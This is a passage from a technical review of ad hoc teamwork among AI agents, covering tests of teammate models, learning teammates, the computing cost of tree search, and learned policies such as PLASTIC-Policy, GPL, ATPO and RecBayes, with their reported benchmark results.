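One part of the test is a score for how well the observed actions fit the model. A simple score divides the model's probability for the observed action by its highest probability for any action at that step, then averages these ratios over time. In an illustration with five steps and three actions, the model gave the observed actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Its highest probabilities at those steps were 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The average score is 0.47, while a teammate that followed the model would average about 0.81.

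To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, the program also samples actions from the model at every step and scores those. It repeats this 50 times to see how much the scores differ when the model is correct, then fits a curve to these differences. It rejects the model if the real difference falls too far into the curve's tail.

The researchers first tried this on teammates that chose actions according to random probabilities, in interactions of 10,000 steps. With most combinations of scores, the result was correct at nearly every step, even with 20 possible actions. Each update took less than 10 milliseconds. But a pursuit task often ends in fewer than 30 steps, so the agent may not collect enough evidence in time.

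The test was less reliable with teammates that respond to the agent. It usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones, because the agent's choices never led to the situations where the model was wrong. Accuracy improved substantially when the agent acted at random, since it then saw more of its teammate's behaviour. An ad hoc agent would have to give up reward to explore this way.

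### Teammates who learn

The pursuit predators respond to the agent's position, which an ordinary model can represent. A teammate that learns is harder to plan for because it may act differently the next time it is in the same position. In their 2016 article, Barrett and colleagues assume that teammates do not learn and leave learning teammates for future research.

A teammate might expect a reward of 0.8 from waiting beside a heavy item and 0.3 from collecting light ones. Each time it waits in vain, it halves its estimate for waiting. After two failures that estimate is 0.2, which is below the 0.3 for light items, so the teammate leaves. A planner that treats the teammate's behaviour as fixed will still expect it to be waiting when the forager it controls arrives.

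If the agent knows how its teammate learns, it can treat the learning rule as a type. Albrecht and Stone give the example of Q-learning, which updates its estimates of action values after every reward. The simulator then has to update the teammate's estimates during each rollout, and the planner has to store values by history, as Bayes-adaptive search does, which makes the tree larger. The convergence guarantee for Bayes' rule still holds because a type may depend on the whole history, but the set of types must include the correct learning rule.

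When a teammate learns, the agent's early mistakes can also have lasting effects. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, an agent played 78 kinds of two-player game, including some where the players' interests conflicted. Some of its partners learned by counting its past actions and choosing the best reply. The partner's true type was always among the agent's ten candidates, and the agent often identified it within five rounds. Even so, the agent's starting belief could affect its average payoff over thousands of rounds. Different starting beliefs led to different opening moves, which changed what the partner learned about the agent and how the partner played afterwards.

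Looking further ahead sometimes reduced this effect, because the agent could see how to lead its partner back to better play. In other cases it increased the effect, because types that behaved alike in the short term differed later, so the agent's opening moves depended more on its starting belief.

### Defences and their costs

A designer can include more types to make it more likely that one resembles the real teammate. The agent then needs only a few more observations to identify the teammate's type. If every action is twice as likely under the true type as under any other, the agent needs six observations to become 95 per cent certain with four types and 11 with 64. But it has to evaluate all 64 models after each observation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore advise against including types that behave very similarly, because they add computation but little variety.

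They also recommend including a model that learns from the current teammate, as the decision tree did in the 2011 pursuit test. If this model is guaranteed to learn the teammate's true behaviour, the set of types eventually stops being critical. That guarantee is hard to meet in a short task, and the model can learn only from situations the agent reaches.

Softened probabilities keep the agent from ruling out a type or an action too early. The polynomial weights update softens the agent's beliefs but slows learning. The designer can also give every action a small probability in the simulator, which may make plans more robust to unexpected behavior, as Barrett and colleagues suggested for the random predators.

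Softening the teammate model makes the agent undervalue plans that depend on reliable teammates. Suppose a teammate always does its part in a ten-step plan that earns a reward of 1, but the softened model gives it only a 95 per cent chance of doing so at each step. The simulated plan succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, so the agent would rather work alone to collect an item worth 0.7. Softening also gives each action more possible successor states in the search tree.

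Shorter rollouts give errors less time to build up. Luo and colleagues cite this as the reason some planners with learned models look fewer than ten steps ahead. On the 20×20 pursuit grid, where captures took 20 steps or more on average, most such rollouts would end before the prey was caught. The planner would then have to estimate the value of the position where the rollout stopped, and that estimate could be wrong too.

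When a test rejects every type, the agent can switch to a safe fallback policy. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* mentions maximin, which chooses the action with the best result in the worst case. In foraging, the worst case is a teammate who never helps, so an agent using maximin would collect light items and leave the heavy ones. In pursuit, the prey can escape unless all four predators cooperate, so the worst case is the same whatever the agent does, and maximin gives no guidance.

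## Computing time, and learned policies as the alternative

Even with good teammate models, an agent has to finish its search before its next move is due. Search time depends on how many steps the planner simulates and how long the teammate models take to return an action at each step.

### The cost of one decision

At every simulated step, the planner queries one model per teammate and then moves the environment forward once. One decision therefore takes at most

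rollouts × horizon × (teammates × time per model query + time per environment step)

This is an upper limit because a rollout stops early if the task ends before the horizon. The number of types doesn't appear in the formula, because extra types only lengthen the belief update, which happens once per real step.

In Albrecht and Stone's smaller foraging world, 300 rollouts of 100 steps with one teammate require up to 30,000 queries to the teammate model per decision. In the larger world, 500 rollouts of 100 steps with two teammates require up to 100,000. Many of these queries are slow because a simulated forager that has chosen a destination runs an A* path search to find its next step. Parameter estimation adds 0.03 to 2.3 seconds for each type the agent updates.

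The table shows how long 100,000 queries take at three speeds, excluding time for the environment. The last column covers 150 decisions, the limit for one task in the larger world.

| Time per query | One decision | 150 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds (a simple rule) | 1 second | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 millisecond | 100 seconds | about 4 hours |
| 1 second (a slow language model) | about 28 hours | about 174 days |

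For a fixed number of rollouts, total query time rises in proportion to the number of teammates. At 10 microseconds per query, the queries for 500 rollouts of 100 steps take 1 second with two teammates and 5 seconds with ten. The total rises faster if each query also takes longer in a larger team, as it may for a teammate-aware predator, which plans its route around all its partners.

The number of rollouts needed for a good plan can rise much more steeply. In the earlier example of the risky action, the search needed 750 rollouts with three erratic teammates, 3,750 with four and about 59 million with ten. With 100 steps per rollout and 10 microseconds per teammate-model query, those searches would take about 2 seconds, 15 seconds and almost seven days. The increase would be far smaller with predictable teammates.

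### Ways to save time

Two techniques reduce computing time without reducing accuracy. Teammates choose their actions simultaneously, so the simulator can query their models in parallel, and with enough processors the time per step doesn't grow with the number of teammates. The program can also store a model's action probabilities for a state and reuse them when another rollout reaches the same state. This helps mainly near the root, because states deeper in the tree rarely recur.

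Running several rollouts at once saves more time but changes the search. Suppose a language model takes one second to answer a batch of 100 queries. With two teammates, the planner can then advance 50 rollouts together, and 500 rollouts of 100 steps take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, instead of 28 hours. But UCT normally chooses each rollout's actions using the results of all earlier ones. With batches of 50, it updates its statistics only ten times, and without some correction all the rollouts in a batch would start with the same action.

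*JaxAHT* uses parallel hardware to train and test ad hoc agents, and reports a speedup of about 95 times over existing software. This speedup does not carry over directly to tree search, whose rollouts depend on one another.

Keeping the relevant part of the old tree, as Albrecht and Stone did, lets the next search reuse earlier rollouts, and more of them can be reused when teammates are predictable. Suppose 180 of 300 rollouts began with the action the agent then took. If three teammates are each 90 per cent predictable and make their most likely moves, about 131 of those rollouts passed through the state that actually followed. If the teammates choose evenly among 125 joint responses, only one or two did. However, the old rollouts used old parameter estimates. If the agent has just learned that a teammate sees only half as far as previously estimated, the 131 old returns were simulated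 with the wrong teammate model, and they still make up 30 per cent of the data after 300 new rollouts.

Cutting the horizon from 100 steps to 20 makes a search about five times as fast, but the planner then needs an estimate of the final position's value. With a discount factor of 0.95, that estimate has a weight of 0.36 in the return, so an error of 0.5 in the estimate makes the return wrong by about 0.18. With a horizon of ten steps, the return would be wrong by 0.30. More rollouts do not reduce this error. An error that is the same for every action does no harm, but if the estimate overvalues standing beside heavy items, the planner would keep sending the forager to items nobody will help it lift.

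A fast copy trained on a slow teammate model's answers can replace it during search. Czechowski and Oliehoek trained networks to imitate teammates that run their own tree searches, which avoids running a teammate's search inside every simulated step. If a language model takes one second per answer, collecting 20,000 answers one at a time would take about five and a half hours. A copy trained on those answers that runs in 10 microseconds would cut the time for the decision from 28 hours to one second. However, the copy adds model error, especially in states unlike its training data.

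The simplest way to reduce computing time is to run fewer rollouts. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (2020) tested this in *Pac-Man*, where the simulator moves ghosts rather than teammates. An ordinary search took about 200 seconds per move. A search guided by logical rules took about three times as long and won 85 per cent of games. Cutting its rollouts and samples reduced the time to 5 seconds per move, and it still won 76 per cent. The unguided search won only 26 per cent even with the longer computing time, so the guidance helped far more than the extra time did.

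### Training before the team meets

An agent can also do most of its computation before it meets its team. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error and stores the result as a policy, so choosing an action during play takes one quick calculation. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search combined with neural networks, reports that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation to train and almost none per decision, while Monte Carlo tree search needs no training but has to plan at every decision.

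*An investigation of belief-free DRL and MCTS for inspection and maintenance planning* (2023) compares the computing time of the two methods on a single-agent problem. Training networks with different settings took about 150 minutes in total, after which the time per decision was negligible. Tree search needed no training but took seconds per decision, and its settings still had to be tuned, which was slow because every test required many searches. A trained network completed a million test runs in 20 seconds, whereas tree search took 20 minutes for 1,000. At that rate, a million would take two weeks.

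According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a dominant method in ad hoc teamwork is now to train one agent with a diverse population of teammates. An older method trains a separate policy for each known team and chooses among those policies during play.

### PLASTIC-Policy in robot football

Barrett and colleagues used the older method for half field offense, a simulated football task. The attackers must score within 500 steps (50 seconds), before the defenders win the ball or it leaves the defenders' half of the pitch. Positions and speeds are continuous, and every player must act every 100 milliseconds.

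This leaves little time for search. In the full version, four attackers face five defenders, so a simulator would have to move eight other players at each step. If each player's move takes 10 microseconds to compute, 100 milliseconds allow 10,000 moves, enough for two and a half rollouts of 500 steps. Barrett and colleagues also expected UCT to suffer from errors in its model of the game's physics.

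The agent played 100,000 episodes with each of seven teams, six of them from the top eight in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league. At normal speed, 700,000 episodes of up to 50 seconds could take as long as 400 days, but the simulator can run faster than that and many games can run in parallel. For each of the agent's actions, the program stored the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

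Fitted Q iteration then repeatedly applied the Bellman equation to these records instead of to every possible state. Because no continuous state ever recurs exactly, the program described each state by 20 features, such as the open angle to the goal, and shared its estimates among similar states. The agent chose among high-level actions such as shooting, passing to a particular teammate or moving towards the nearest opponent.

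During play, PLASTIC-Policy updates a weight for each past team with the polynomial weights rule and follows the policy for the team with the highest weight. Barrett and colleagues compared it with a single policy trained on data from all seven teams. They also compared it with a bandit method that tried the seven policies and evaluated them only by whether the team scored.

In a smaller version with one teammate and two defenders, the single policy scored in 38.2 per cent of episodes. The bandit took about 1,750 episodes to match that rate and reached 41.8 per cent after about 10,000. PLASTIC-Policy was significantly better than both throughout the first 25 episodes, and it soon matched an agent that knew its team from the start. After five episodes, it gave the correct team the highest weight 90 per cent of the time. PLASTIC-Policy learned much faster because it compared the players' movements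 with its records after every action, while the bandit got only one noisy result per episode.

With three teammates and five defenders, PLASTIC-Policy was significantly better than both alternatives from the third episode on. The bandit took 12,000 episodes to outperform the single policy, which scored 35.0 per cent of the time.

In the full version, every method scored in roughly 30 to 38 per cent of episodes, including one that picked a policy at random, so recognising the team raised the scoring rate by only a few percentage points. The agent had trained with all seven teams, so these results show only that it can recognise a team it already knows. The pursuit tests with student predators included teams the agent had not encountered before.

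### Teams that change size

A policy whose inputs describe three teammates cannot take a fourth into account. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) removed this limit for open teams, in which agents join and leave without notice. Its method, GPL, uses graph neural networks, which apply the same small network to every agent or pair of agents and combine the results, so the number of agents can change at any time.

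GPL has three parts. One summarises each teammate's behaviour so far as a list of numbers that serves as its type. Another uses these types to predict each teammate's next action, and the last estimates the value of joint actions. With a single teammate, GPL then values its own action a as

Q(a) = Σ π(b) · Q(a, b)

The sum runs over the teammate's possible actions b, and π(b) is the predicted probability of each. If loading together is worth 1, loading alone is worth 0, and the teammate will load with probability 0.7, then the expected value of loading is 0.7.

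With more teammates, GPL splits the value of a joint action into terms for single agents and pairs, as the planner of Choudhury and colleagues does. It can then average each term separately. If the agent and ten teammates have five actions each, there are almost 49 million joint actions, but GPL needs only 55 values for single agents and 1,375 for pairs.

GPL therefore has an explicit teammate model, as a tree-search planner does, but applies it only to the current step, because the values learned in training already account for the consequences of later steps. This makes decisions fast, but if a teammate behaves unlike any in training, both the prediction and the values may be wrong, and the agent cannot correct the values by searching ahead.

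Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) report in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* that GPL earned significantly higher returns than other reinforcement learning methods, including when teammates came and went in patterns not seen in training. Rahman and colleagues attribute this result to the graph networks and joint-action values, which let the agent learn how each teammate's actions affect it.

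They also extended GPL to agents that see only part of the environment. The best returns came from autoencoders, networks that learn to compress observations into a short summary. Particle-based methods kept better track of teammates who were out of sight, but represented the rest of the state less accurately and achieved lower returns.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* that GPL's way of splitting up joint-action values lacked a convincing explanation. They derived one from the theory of how coalitions share gains and used it to build a modified algorithm, CIAO.

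### Recognising a team without seeing its actions

PLASTIC-Policy and GPL both need to observe what the teammates do. ATPO does not, and it also allows for an unknown task. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2023), in *Making Friends in the Dark*, give the agent a library of models, each of which combines one possible task with one possible teammate behaviour. A standard solver computes a policy for every model in advance. During play, the agent updates its belief about the models from its own limited observations and mixes their policies:

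π(a) = Σ p(k) · πₖ(a)

Here p(k) is the current probability of model k, and πₖ(a) is the probability that its policy gives to action a.

This mixture does not account for the size of the rewards. Suppose a forager can collect a small item worth 0.9 alone, or try for a heavy item worth 1 that it can load only if its teammate is a helper, which has probability 0.55. The policy for helpers chooses the heavy item and the policy for non-helpers chooses the small one, so ATPO goes for the heavy item 55 per cent of the time and earns about 0.71 on average. A planner that samples teammate types in its rollouts would value the heavy item at 0.55 and always take the small one.

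Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO with one teammate in 11 settings, using 70 models with up to 4,831 states each. ATPO scored between 84 and 99.7 on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 100 is the score of an agent that sees the whole state and knows the best policy.

These scores are less impressive when the policies in the library resemble one another. In three of the 11 settings, an agent that picked a stored policy at random at each step did as well as ATPO or slightly better. ATPO's inference clearly helped elsewhere, such as in one version of pursuit, where ATPO scored 82.7 points and the random agent 35.3. When the library for a simple navigation task grew from 2 models to 32, ATPO's score fell gradually but stayed above 70.

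Solving one model before play took 43 seconds on average in the smallest setting and almost 12 hours in the largest. *RecBayes* avoids these detailed models. The agent trains a policy for each combination of team and task, and records its own actions and observations. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, then learns to recognise the combination from such a record. During play, the network's probabilities replace p(k) in the mixture.

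The tests used foraging and predator-prey on 7×7 and 10×10 grids, where the agent saw only a 5×5 area around itself. *RecBayes* does not state the team sizes outright, but they were probably small, because the larger grid had 970,200 states, which is exactly the number of ways to place three objects in different cells.

One version of RecBayes was near-optimal in 10 of 12 cases and another in 11. "Near-optimal" means a score above 0.90 on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the original team member scores 1. Random agents are so slow that an agent can score above 0.90 and still be much slower than the teammate it replaced. For example, both versions count as near-optimal on the larger foraging grid with an unknown team and task, but the team averaged 37.4 or 35.5 steps with RecBayes, depending on the version, compared with 10.3 for the original team.

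Part of this gap comes from the policies rather than from failure to recognise the team, since agents that knew the team and task in advance still took 26.7 and 18.8 steps in the same setting. *JaxAHT* similarly finds that training agents from scratch with reinforcement learning gives too low an estimate of how well an agent could do with a given team.

### Search and learned policies compared

Search has its clearest advantage when known types of teammate appear in new mixtures, because PLASTIC-Policy needs a separate policy for each mixture. Even if order doesn't matter, four types in three places make 20 mixtures, which would take two million training episodes at the 100,000 per policy used in football. Mirsky and colleagues therefore consider type-based planning more suitable when the agent is likely to meet new combinations. GPL reduces this advantage because it assigns a type to each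 teammate separately.

A library of policies might also be useful with teams other than those it was made for. In *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025) use all the stored policies instead of selecting one. For each action, generalised policy improvement takes the highest value that any stored policy gives it, then picks the action with the largest such value. The agent can therefore follow different policies in different states.

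Search also adapts more easily when a teammate model changes. The next search uses the new model, whereas PLASTIC-Policy has to compute a new policy. Barrett and colleagues pointed out this difference but did not test it.

They think learned policies have the greatest advantage in complex tasks such as football. The pursuit results showed that a large number of states does not by itself rule out search. A policy trained in the real environment also avoids plans that work only because of a mistake in the simulator.

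Whether search or training takes less time overall depends on how often the agent will play. A planner with hand-written models can start at once. At one second per decision, it can make 43,200 decisions, enough for 288 foraging tasks of 150 steps each, in the 12 hours ATPO needed to solve one of its largest models. Training takes less time overall for a robot that will work with the same few teams for years. Search is the better choice for a single meeting with strangers, if the agent has suitable models and its teammates can wait while it plans.

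It is much less clear whether search or a learned policy performs better on the same task. Barrett and colleagues tested their planner only in pursuit and PLASTIC-Policy only in football. The closest to a direct comparison is *TEAMSTER*, which presents an agent that learns separate models of the environment and its teammates, and tests it against both methods in four domains. *TEAMSTER* reports that the new agent is more flexible than the planner, because it does not need a perfect hand-written model of the environment, and more robust and efficient than PLASTIC-Policy, because it keeps adapting to new teammates. These findings compare each older method with the new agent, so they do not show whether the planner or PLASTIC-Policy performs better.

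Rahman and colleagues compared GPL only with other learning methods, and the tests of ATPO and RecBayes also left out tree search. *JaxAHT* ran a large benchmark with equal computing budgets and found no ad hoc teamwork algorithm that was consistently best. Modelling the other agents helped mainly in tasks where they had distinct roles. No published experiment appears to have given a UCT planner and a graph-based policy the same teammates and time per move.
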